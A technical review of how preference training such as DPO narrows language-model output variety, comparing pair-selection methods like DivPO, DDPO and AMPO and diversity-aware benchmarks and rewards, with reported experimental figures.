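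Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the description of the time metaphors was wrong, because there is one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In the original researchers' data, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The correction doesn't make the models look more varied. Among the new answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, fewer than two equally common ones would give. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the claim, since it was the least varied of 12 topics in comparisons of answers from the same model.

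Schaeffer and colleagues' last objection is to a conclusion they quote from Jiang and colleagues, that lasting solutions must come from training. They argue that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, is little evidence about other ways of getting variety from a finished model, especially since the evidence that min-p increases variety is poor. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt and got the largest effect by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2, a measure of how many directions the embeddings of all the models' answers spread over. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the share it could not classify roughly doubled. Rewording the prompt therefore changes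 the embeddings reliably, but the evidence that it produces more ideas is much weaker, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't determine whether the answers stayed as good.

In another version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues already concede some of this. They call the two groups "visually prominent regions" of a two-dimensional picture, warn that the unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline, and describe training as one part of a broader solution. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not resolve whether the Artificial Hivemind is real. They lack the comparable set of human answers needed to settle the question. They tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

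Comparing a model's answers with people's matters because less variety isn't always worse. If 85% of people would choose the ancient metaphor "time is a river", a model that chooses it equally often is reproducing human habits. A model can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues describe over-dispersion, in which a model's answers vary more than the human distribution it is supposed to match. Matching human variety is the right target for simulating survey respondents, for example, but someone who wants 20 fresh metaphors would prefer a model with more variety than people show.

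None of this shows that the choice of preference pairs is the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may resemble each other because they were trained on shared data or on other models' output, but they leave the question open. Similar evaluators could also contribute, and comparing finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A clean test of the selection rule

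To find out what top-score selection itself does, a researcher has to change the selection rule and nothing else. Every version of the experiment should start with the same model, the same prompts and the same saved pool of answers for each prompt, scored once by the same evaluator. In the lighthouse pool from earlier, with scores of 8.1, 7.9, 7.8 and 4.0, top-score selection always chooses the 8.1 answer. An alternative rule would choose at random from the three good answers. Both rules would reject the 4.0 answer, so the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers would be almost the same, 4.1 points under top-score selection and 3.9 under the random rule. Any difference in variety would then come from always preferring the top answer.

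A third version should shuffle the scores within each pool before applying top-score selection. The evaluator then can't favour any kind of answer, so any loss of variety comes from DPO or chance. This control is needed because DPO narrowed answers even under equal rewards in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues. Varying the pool size, N, from 2 to 8 would add a further check. If selection causes the loss, it should grow with N under the real scores but not under the shuffled ones.

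The training settings must also match, including the loss, β, the learning rate and the number of updates, and each rule needs runs with several random seeds. Even with equal numbers of updates, a rule that gives more consistent pairs may change the model faster. A slower rule would then seem to preserve variety just because the model had learned less. The researcher should therefore save copies of the model throughout training and compare variety at equal quality as well as at equal numbers of updates. The stopping point matters in practice. In the *Olmo 3* experiments, scores on two benchmarks stopped improving after about 75,000–100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics benchmark were still rising.

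The rules should also not differ in the length of the answers they pick. In a fifth of *Olmo 3*'s unfiltered GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. *Olmo 3* limited the difference to 100 tokens for its chat pairs, and a test could apply the same limit to every rule.

The researcher could measure variety with distinct_k, counting only answers that pass a quality threshold, as judged by people or an evaluator that played no part in the selection. The test also needs enough prompts to detect a difference between models. In the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, the average number of different answers in ten had a standard error of about 0.25. If the errors are independent, two models would have to differ by about 0.7 answers for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, and detecting a difference half that size would take four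 times as many prompts. Testing every model on the same prompts would reduce the number needed.

Experiments with the alternative selection methods DivPO and ReDiPO include ordinary DPO as a baseline. These experiments are evidence about selection to the extent that they meet these conditions. A test over several rounds can give every method the same pool of answers only in the first round. After that, each model has to generate its own answers, and the growing difference between the pools is part of the effect being studied.

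## When is the highest-rated answer the right one to prefer?

Developers still pair the best answer in a pool with the worst. In the preference stage described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, they sampled four answers per prompt, scored them with gpt-oss-120b, and took the highest-rated as chosen and the lowest-rated as rejected. They broke ties at random and dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The best evidence for this practice comes from experiments that vary the chosen and rejected answers separately. In these experiments, models do best on standard benchmarks when the chosen answer is near the top of the pool, though it need not be the highest-rated one.

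### Which positions in the pool work best

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of growing the pool from 5 to 200 answers. They trained four models on UltraFeedback prompts: their own fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the developers' instruct versions of both. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

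Drawing more samples did not reliably improve training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-rated answers, even though larger pools contain better top answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 23.8% before training. After training, its win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other three models' win rates fluctuated or eventually declined.

To find out which answer in the pair caused the problem, they computed the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the 200 scores for each prompt. They picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two SDs above and below it. Seven answers can form 21 pairs, so they trained 84 models from four starting models. The table shows some results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including a later run with 400 samples.

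| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate, 200 samples | Win rate, 400 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 43.11% | 42.01% |
| Highest | 2 SD below the mean | 48.12% | 49.09% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 2 SD below the mean | 48.18% | 50.71% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 1 SD above the mean | 34.63% | 35.15% |

Replacing the lowest-rated answer with one 2 standard deviations below the mean, as the rejected answer, added 5 to 7 points. Replacing the highest-rated answer with one 2 standard deviations above the mean, as the preferred answer, made almost no difference with 200 samples. The problem was therefore mainly the choice of rejected answer. Models trained on pairs with a small gap in ratings did worst, although no pairing left a model below its starting point.

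The best result with 200 samples is about 3 points above the usual recipe with five, but that gain is uncertain. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% can have a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Meng and colleagues also reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples on the same model, so two teams' results for the usual recipe differ by as much as the gain. The similar pattern across four models is stronger evidence than any single result.

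Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting, because pairing the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. Their mathematical argument relies on putting the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, but that loss doesn't contain them. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 200 answers is often broken, for example cut off halfway, and a model can learn to avoid such answers without learning to write better ones.

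Their remedy is to pair the highest-rated of all N samples, as the chosen answer, with the lowest-rated of five random samples, as the rejected one, so a larger N improves only the chosen answer. Win rates rose for all four models as N grew to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. They call the lowest of five a stand-in for the answer two standard deviations (SD) below the mean, but if ratings follow a bell curve, it averages only 1.16 SD below. The exact position may not matter much, since rejecting answers 1 SD below the mean gave a 48.27% win rate with 400 samples.

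The remedy could reduce variety, which the experiments didn't measure. The bound given earlier allows the chosen answers to lie up to 4.3 nats from the model's original distribution at N = 200, compared with 0.8 at N = 5. But in the same experiments, choosing the highest-rated answer had no consistent advantage over choosing one 2 SD above the mean. If the scores in a pool of 200 follow a bell curve, about five answers score above that level, and a developer could choose among them for variety. Smaller pools leave less choice, because the second best of five answers averages only 0.50 SD above the mean.

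### How much the quality of the chosen answer matters

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines how well DPO works. Suppose the chosen answers follow a distribution π_w and the rejected ones independently follow π_l. They prove that the model minimising the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

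Training makes an answer more likely if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If two sets of rejected answers differ only in kinds of answers that are rare among the chosen ones, they can produce nearly the same model. This makes it plausible that the rejected answers matter less than the chosen ones, but doesn't prove it, because the formula depends on how answers are distributed in both groups.

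In a test on a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than that of the rejected one. The test used five answers of graded quality to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. When the worst answer was always rejected, raising the chosen answer from low to best quality increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always chosen, changing the rejected one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

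In a further test, they improved the chosen answers while keeping the score gap about the same, which raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers fixed raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The two changes weren't equally large, but improving the chosen answers still helped more after correcting for that. Each extra point of reward in the chosen answer added 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate, while each extra point of gap added less than 0.9. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, better chosen answers added only 0.7 to 2.8 points and a wider gap added nothing, so the strong effect is mainly on what a judge prefers in open conversation.

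*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports evidence that improving the chosen answers helps only up to a point. Its experiments trained copies of the same Tülu 3 model on 21 sets of answer pairs from models of different sizes. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as the one in training, better ones added little. Chosen answers with an average grade of 3.98 gave a benchmark average of 63.4, while the original Tülu 3 pairs, whose chosen answers averaged 4.44, gave 63.0.

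A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why mediocre chosen answers can work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO taught it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1. DPO had extended the difference between the two answers far beyond anything in the data, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers reduced the number to 4.4. In the *Olmo 3* experiments, fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered every score, while training the model to prefer them over a much weaker model's answers brought strong gains in mathematics and coding.

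These findings are compatible if the lower-quality chosen answers that Pan and colleagues used were worse than what the Tülu model already wrote. Under these findings, a developer has some freedom to choose a good answer because it is rare, as long as the rejected one is clearly worse.

The formula also shows how the same mechanism can narrow a model. In the earlier example, A, B and C start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and C wins 83.2% of pools of eight. If the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the model, it sometimes outscores the chosen one, which keeps the optimum finite. With β = 1, the optimum then matches the winners' percentages exactly, so C gets 83.2%. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and C gets more than 99.999%.

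### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

Two answers usually differ in tone, length and layout as well as in merit, and DPO can learn any of these differences. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the difference is useful, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here r_Δ is the reward gap, e_Δ is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The function σ comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. A pair gets a high value if the evaluator scores one answer much higher than the other but the two are otherwise similar. The measure also favours short answers, because e_Δ tends to grow with length.

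A comparison using Llama-2-7B-Chat supports using an evaluator to rank the model's own answers. The model began with an AlpacaEval win rate of 12.6%. Training it on pairs of its own highest- and lowest-rated answers raised this to 22.4%. Training it instead on pairs from two other models gave 14.1% when a reward model picked the winner, and 13.3% when the stronger model's answer always won. Across many datasets, average distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone.

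Huang and Goyal then selected the pair in each pool with the highest DCRM, even if it didn't include the top-scored answer. The win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on its own samples, but barely changed for Llama-2. Removing the reward gap from the formula cut Llama-2's result from 22.4% to 14.8%, so similarity between the answers helps only if one is also better. The p_Δ term might reduce the pull towards typical text, since it favours pairs whose answers are about equally probable, but Huang and Goyal didn't test this.

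Consistent differences in style are a particular problem when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove that if a feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen answers and p_r of the rejected ones, it alone predicts the label with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

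If the larger model's answer is always the chosen one, and the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points identify the chosen answer 75% of the time, and more data doesn't help. Training a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on such pairs lowered its average score on four benchmarks by 0.14 points, while training it on judge-ranked answers from many models raised the average by 4.80. This supports using a judge, although the two datasets also differed in how many models wrote the answers. For most of the models tested, training on answers from more models without a judge recovered part of the gain.

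DPO can also fail on good pairs because of the training settings. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO on pairs of answers from one strong and one weak model, which at first lowered the trained model's accuracy. That model sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, and a mechanism for balancing the load among them had changed the main subnetwork for 54% of tokens. When the developers switched this mechanism off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.

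### What single-answer benchmarks leave out

In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares one answer per prompt with a fixed opponent's answer. In MT-Bench, a judge grades the answers out of ten. Judging a single answer can't reveal a loss of variety, but it is the normal way to test language models. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) examined 67 benchmark papers from two conferences and found that over 90% evaluate only a single or best answer.

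They propose a score that also counts later answers. A user reads one answer and asks for another with probability p, called patience. With k samples, the score is

$$\frac{n_1u_1 + p\,n_2u_2 + \dots + p^{k-1}n_ku_k}{1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

where u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and n_i is 1 if the answer differs meaningfully from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. Compare a model that repeats one perfect answer ten times with a model that gives ten different answers of quality 5. At p = 0, which is an ordinary benchmark, they score 10 and 5. At p = 0.8, the value used in NoveltyBench, they score 2.2 and 5. The order changes at a patience of about 0.5.

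The same reversal occurs in real models. Gemma 2 27B beats the 2B version on a single answer, but with ten samples and p = 0.8, the 27B model scores 3.77 and the 2B model 4.63. Variety alone isn't enough, since Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models tested, 6.74 out of ten, but scored only 2.81. The quality ratings came from a Skywork reward model, and tests by Jiang and colleagues suggest that such models' ratings match people's poorly on open-ended answers.

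An automatic judge can also be wrong about the single answer it sees. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to be harmless, using a weak reward model as the judge. Win rates often exceeded 90%, but accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could fall by more than ten points. Accuracy fell less with stronger judges. Xiao and colleagues tested their best recipe on four academic benchmarks and found no loss, so their win rates probably don't hide a similar drop. However, those benchmarks don't measure variety either.

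### Checkable answers and open questions

Preferring the highest-rated answer makes the most sense when a prompt has one right answer and the evaluator can recognise it. Zhang and colleagues looked for open-ended requests in a million real ChatGPT conversations and found that the vast majority of prompts didn't allow several valid answers.

When a program or a reliable label can check the answer, a developer doesn't need to rank the correct ones. The model in *Q-Reflector* (2026) looks at screenshots taken before and after an action in a graphical interface and gives a verdict. Its developers sampled five responses per case and paired one that had the correct verdict with one that had the wrong verdict. But a response can have the correct verdict and a wrong explanation, so some chosen responses may teach bad reasoning.

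Even on tasks with checkable answers, variety helps when a developer can sample many attempts. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem on 40% of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the first model does better, solving 50% to the second's 40%. With ten independent attempts, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. Training a model to repeat its most reliable method can therefore improve its first attempt while making the other nine less useful.

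For open requests, the evidence supports preferring a good answer to a clearly worse one, but it doesn't support always choosing the highest-rated. In the lighthouse pool from earlier, choosing the 7.8 line instead of the 8.1 line lowers the chosen score by less than 0.2 SD. In the experiment with 200 samples, the gap was probably larger. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest-rated answer would be about 0.75 SD above the one that scored 2 SD above the mean, yet choosing the lower one did no measurable harm.

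## How can pairs be chosen so that good but rare answers are kept?

A developer can choose a good answer that the model seldom writes instead of the top-scored one. Lanchantin and colleagues' Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) makes this a rule. It changes only which two answers form a pair, and the pairs then go into the ordinary DPO loss (with β = 0.1 in all their experiments).

### How DivPO picks a pair

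For each prompt, the procedure has four steps.

1. Sample N answers and score them with a reward model.
2. Take the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the pool and multiply it by a threshold ρ, which lies between 0 and 50%.
3. Put every answer within that distance of the highest score into a high group, and every answer within that distance of the lowest score into a low group.
4. Mark the most diverse answer in the high group as chosen and the least diverse answer in the low group as rejected.

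The next table applies the rule to a pool of six answers with ρ = 20%. Diversity here is negative log-probability, so a higher number means the model is less likely to write that answer.

| Score | Negative log-probability | Group | Top-score selection | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | High | Chosen | |
| 9.2 | 35 | High | | |
| 8.6 | 50 | High | | Chosen |
| 5 | 30 | Neither | | |
| 2.4 | 15 | Low | | Rejected |
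| 1 | 40 | Low | Rejected | |

The scores span 9 points, and 20% of that is 1.8, so the high group starts at 8.2 and the low group ends at 2.8. DivPO pairs the 8.6 answer with the 2.4 answer, while top-score selection pairs the 10-point answer with the 1-point answer. Rejecting the 2.4 answer is also sensible because the model is about 70 billion times as likely to produce it as the 1-point answer.

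At ρ = 0, DivPO picks the same pair as top-score selection. A larger ρ gives more answers to choose from but guarantees a smaller score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The gap is at least 1 − 2ρ times the range of scores, which is 60% of the range at ρ = 20% and 20% at ρ = 40%. At ρ = 50%, every answer is eligible to be either chosen or rejected, and the guaranteed gap is zero.

The threshold depends on the scores in the pool rather than a fixed standard of quality. In the lighthouse pool from earlier, with scores of 8.1, 7.9, 7.8 and 4.0, a ρ of 10% puts all three good lines in the high group. If the worst line had scored 7.0, only the 8.1 line would have qualified, even though the three good lines were the same. DivPO therefore leaves the least room to choose by rarity when all the answers are of similar quality, which is when doing so is safest.

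### What counts as rare

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of diversity. With the probability measure, an answer is more diverse if the model gives it a lower probability. With the word-frequency measure, it is more diverse if its words are less common among the answers in its group. For the third, they prompted Llama 3.1 405B to pick the most and least unique answers.

The probability measure takes the least computation, because it needs no comparison between answers. It also works against typicality bias, since it favours the less familiar of two good answers. But it measures how rare an exact text is, so a stock plot in unusual words can count as diverse. Longer texts also have lower total probabilities. A 50-word answer that averages one nat of negative log-probability per word has the same total as a 25-word answer that averages two, although the longer answer's wording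 is more predictable. Dividing the log-probability by length removes this effect, and Lanchantin and colleagues did so in one experiment but not in another.

The rule can also concentrate training on one rare answer. In the earlier example, the model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If one answer scored 0.30 is added to every pool of eight, then at ρ = 20%, A, B and C all enter the high group, since their scores are 0.78 to 0.80. DivPO no longer rejects A, but with the probability measure it chooses C whenever C appears, which is in 83.2% of pools, just as top-score selection did.

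If the developer keeps training on these fixed pairs, C can become more common than A. Another answer replaces C as the rarest if the developer instead samples and selects again with the newest model. This problem affects long answers less, because the least probable text is usually different in every pool.

### Names, cities and occupations

The persona experiment, in which DPO made invented people more alike, also tested DivPO. Every valid (correctly formatted) description earned the same reward, so the valid descriptions could not be split into high- and low-reward groups. Lanchantin and colleagues instead formed pairs from valid descriptions, choosing a rare one and rejecting a common one. They also paired random valid descriptions with random invalid ones so that the model would keep to the format.

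Each model then generated descriptions of 10,000 people. The share of different values was the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid descriptions. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO, with word frequency as the measure and new pairs throughout training, raised the average share to 54.1%, about 30 percentage points above the original model. DPO with new pairs throughout training reached 8.5%. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse persona attributes" is the difference between the DivPO and DPO results in percentage points, and DivPO's share was more than six times DPO's.

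Generating new pairs during training (online training) made DivPO's answers up to 9.1 points more diverse than training on a fixed set of pairs (offline training), but it worsened DPO's loss of variety. In online DPO, the model learns from its own increasingly repetitive descriptions, while online DivPO uses such descriptions to identify names that have become too common.

This is an easy test for DivPO because it used a single prompt for both training and testing, and the final measure counted almost exactly what the word-frequency rule selects for. Still, it shows that preference pairs can raise variety above its original level. Raising the sampling temperature also increased variety, but quality fell sharply.

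### Keywords for stories

The keyword experiment comes closer to a clean test of the selection rule. Lanchantin and colleagues asked the same Llama model for five words to use in a story with a given title. They sampled 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. They then trained with DPO and with DivPO, selecting pairs from the same answers and using the same learning rate for 1,000 steps.

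They then sampled 16 answers for each of 1,000 further titles and counted the different words in each set of 16. The maximum is 80 if every answer has five words. The table shows the results with the probability measure. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which ArmoRM scored the trained model's answer higher than the original model's.

| | Different words | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
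| Original model | 47.8 | 0.1178 | |
| Fine-tuning on top-scored answers | 22.8 | 0.1752 | 82.9% |
| DPO, highest against lowest | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7% |

At ρ = 30%, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. That drop is about a fifth of the 0.058 that DPO had gained over the original model. DivPO's win rate was also 16 points lower than DPO's, so the abstract's phrase "similar win rates" doesn't fit this setting. At ρ = 10%, the win rates are similar, but DivPO used only 10% more distinct words.

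Even that 10% is uncertain. At ρ = 1%, DivPO should select nearly the same pairs as DPO, yet the models trained with its three diversity measures produced 26 to 28 different words, compared with DPO's 31. Differences of a few words may therefore come from something other than the selection rule. The rise from 31 to 54 is much too large to explain this way, and the number of different words grew with every increase in ρ.

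The average reward also partly reflects how often a model follows the format, because Lanchantin and colleagues gave a score of zero to answers that did not have exactly five words. This probably explains how DivPO at ρ = 50% could have a higher average reward than the original model but lose most of the comparisons with it. The original model may have written better keywords but broken the five-word rule more often.

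DivPO's main advantage is a better trade-off between reward and variety than the alternatives offer. When the researchers varied the original model's temperature and DPO's β, DivPO was at least as diverse as these baselines at any given average reward. At ρ = 20%, it kept most of the original model's variety and still won three-quarters of the comparisons. Of the three diversity measures, probability worked best. The word-frequency measure needed ρ = 50% to produce about as many different words as the probability measure did at ρ = 30%, and at that setting its win rate was 55.0%. With the judging model as the measure, the win rate at ρ = 50% was 48.2%.

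The gain in variety was much smaller in longer text. DivPO's keywords at ρ = 30% included 75% more different words than DPO's. When the original Llama model wrote one-paragraph stories from each set of keywords, the stories based on DivPO's had 15% more different words than those based on DPO's, and their average reward was 2.3% lower.

These results are good evidence that the selection rule changes variety, because the pools and training settings were the same. They don't show how much of DPO's loss of variety comes from always choosing the top answer, because DivPO both stops doing that and favours rare text. The experiment has no version that picks at random from the high-rated group, so the two effects can't be separated.

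### Ordinary chat requests

For the most realistic test, Lanchantin and colleagues used 10,000 real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled 32 answers per request, scored them with ArmoRM, selected pairs with the probability measure and trained each model for 500 steps. GPT-4, which was not used to select the pairs, then judged the models on AlpacaEval 2. To measure variety, they counted the different words across 32 answers to each test prompt.

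| | Different words | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 1,181 | 42.7% | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 1,178 | 44.1% | 1,835 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 1,327 | 41.7% | 1,985 |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 1,910 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

At ρ = 40%, DivPO restored the variety that DPO had removed and kept DPO's higher win rate. The results are only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that DivPO gives better answers than DPO. The one-point difference at ρ = 40% is smaller than each model's standard error of about 1.4 points, and even the best result, at ρ = 20%, is only 2.8 points above DPO. All four settings up to 40% beat DPO, but they were all compared with the same DPO run, so a slightly unlucky run would make all four look better.

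Longer answers contain more different words, which complicates the comparison with the original model. DPO's answers were 28% shorter than the original model's and had 29% fewer different words, so shortening could account for much of the apparent loss of variety. Length can't account for most of DivPO's advantage over DPO, because DivPO's answers at ρ = 40% were only 12% longer than DPO's but had 46% more different words. Entropy divided by average length fell from roughly 0.12 nats per character for the original model to 0.07 for DPO, which supports a real loss under DPO. For DivPO at ρ = 40%, it was roughly 0.13.

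At ρ = 50%, the win rate was ten points lower than with DPO, and the answers were twice as long. A likely reason is that a chosen answer could now be barely better than the rejected one, so the main difference between them was that the chosen answer was less probable. If the researchers didn't divide the log-probability by length here, the rule also favoured long answers directly.

A safe value of ρ also depends on the size of the pool. In a test with ArmoRM on about 470 new prompts, DivPO's average reward at ρ = 40% was 0.176 with 16 answers per prompt and 0.178 with 32, close to DPO's 0.180 and 0.179, but it fell to 0.144 with 64. If scores follow a bell curve, the high group at ρ = 40% contains about 6 answers out of 16 or 20 out of 64. The rarest of 20 is usually stranger than the rarest of 6, so a larger pool needs a lower ρ. DivPO brought no gain in a later test, which the next section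 covers.

### Weighting the pairs

A developer can also keep several pairs per prompt and give more weight to those with an unusual chosen answer. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, call this diversified DPO (DDPO). They define an answer's deviation as its average distance from all the other answers to the same prompt, and multiply the loss on each pair by the deviation δ_w of the chosen answer:

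$$\ell_{\text{DDPO}} = -\,\delta_w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

As before, h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The method needs at least three answers per prompt, because two answers are always equally far from each other.

When preferences conflict, the weights can change which answer training favours. Suppose a common answer with a deviation of 0.2 beats a rare one with a deviation of 0.4 in 60% of comparisons. The common answer's wins then have a total weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the rare one's have 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Minimising the loss has the same result as if the comparisons were unweighted and the rare answer won 57% of them.

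DDPO needs data in which several different answers to a prompt win comparisons. If the common answer wins every comparison, the weights only slow training down, and the rare answer still ends with no probability. DDPO also can't help a good answer that is never chosen in a pair. In the pool of six above, choosing pairs by top score would produce only one, 10 over 1, and weighting it would do nothing for the 8.6 answer.

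Chung and colleagues took stories from a Reddit forum where users reply to each other's writing prompts, and they measured quality by readers' upvotes. Their best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, matched the diversity of a set of human-written stories, with quality similar to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, diversity rose by 23% and a quality score based on Reddit data fell by 5%. In one prompt, someone asks a newly crowned king why he is shaking. GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the trained model's stories included a dark fantasy about bear princes and a supernatural tale set underwater.

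Quality fell when the training data contained too few stories per prompt, though using better stories or slightly changing the loss corrected this. Different people wrote the stories, so they probably varied more than answers from one instruct model would. The experiment shows that DPO can learn from variety already in the data, which is a different task from finding variety in a model's own samples. The next section covers the paper's comparison of DDPO with DivPO.

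Measures based on wording or embeddings may also overstate how much variety such methods preserve in fiction. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines two less superficial features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening. It reports that the variety of both still collapses under training designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies implicit preference signals. A model could vary the names and settings in its stories and still use the same type of opening every time.

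### Variety among the rejected answers

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, use diversity to decide what the model should avoid. Their method, Active Multi-Preference Optimization (AMPO), keeps the highest-scored answer as the only chosen one and contrasts it with k rejected answers at once. They compare three ways of picking the k:

- BottomK takes the k lowest-scored answers.
- Coreset groups the answers into k clusters by their embeddings and takes the lowest-scored answer from each.
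- Opt-Select looks for k answers that lie close to as many other answers as possible, with more weight on being close to low-scored ones.

The worst answers in a pool may all fail in the same way, and rejecting them would then teach the model about only one kind of failure. Gupta and colleagues sampled 32 answers per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with a Skywork reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 50.8% with BottomK, 52.4% with Coreset and 51.6% with Opt-Select, differences within the benchmark's usual error. Coreset's lead over BottomK was larger on Arena-Hard, at 39.4% to 35.3%.

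None of their results measures the diversity of the trained model's answers. A plot of embeddings shows that Coreset and Opt-Select pick more widely spread answers than BottomK, but training makes those answers less likely. Under the assumptions of the theory behind Opt-Select, the best policy gives the top-scored answer a probability close to 1, leaving little for any other answer.

Coreset may be worse for rare good answers than top-score selection. If the 8.6 answer in the pool of six differs enough from the others to form its own cluster, it is the lowest-scored answer in that cluster because it is the only one, so Coreset rejects it. DivPO, which also selects for diversity, would instead prefer that answer, so the two methods can train the model in opposite directions.

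### Diversity rewards in reinforcement learning

DivPO requires a preference loss, but reinforcement learning can apply a similar idea through the reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer is correct and earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so GRPO does nothing to preserve the rare ones.

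Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, add a diversity credit to the advantage. They first measure how crowded an answer's surroundings are by its average embedding similarity m to the rest of the group, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The diversity D of a group is the average of −log(1 + m) over its answers. An answer's credit is the difference it makes to the group:

$$s_i = D(\text{whole group}) - D(\text{group without answer } i)$$

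Suppose a group contains three identical solutions and one that has nothing in common with them. The group's diversity is −0.38. Removing the unusual solution would lower it to −0.69, so that solution's credit is 0.31. Removing one of the copies would raise it to −0.27, so each copy's credit is −0.11. Li and colleagues prove that an answer's credit always falls as it becomes more similar to any other answer in the group.

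The method multiplies the credit by a weight λ before adding it to the advantage. If all four solutions are correct, the credit alone determines the update, and the unusual solution becomes more likely. If only the unusual one is wrong, its advantage is strongly negative, and adding the credit with a moderate λ doesn't make it positive. If all four are wrong, the method makes the unusual mistake more likely, which may help the model explore.

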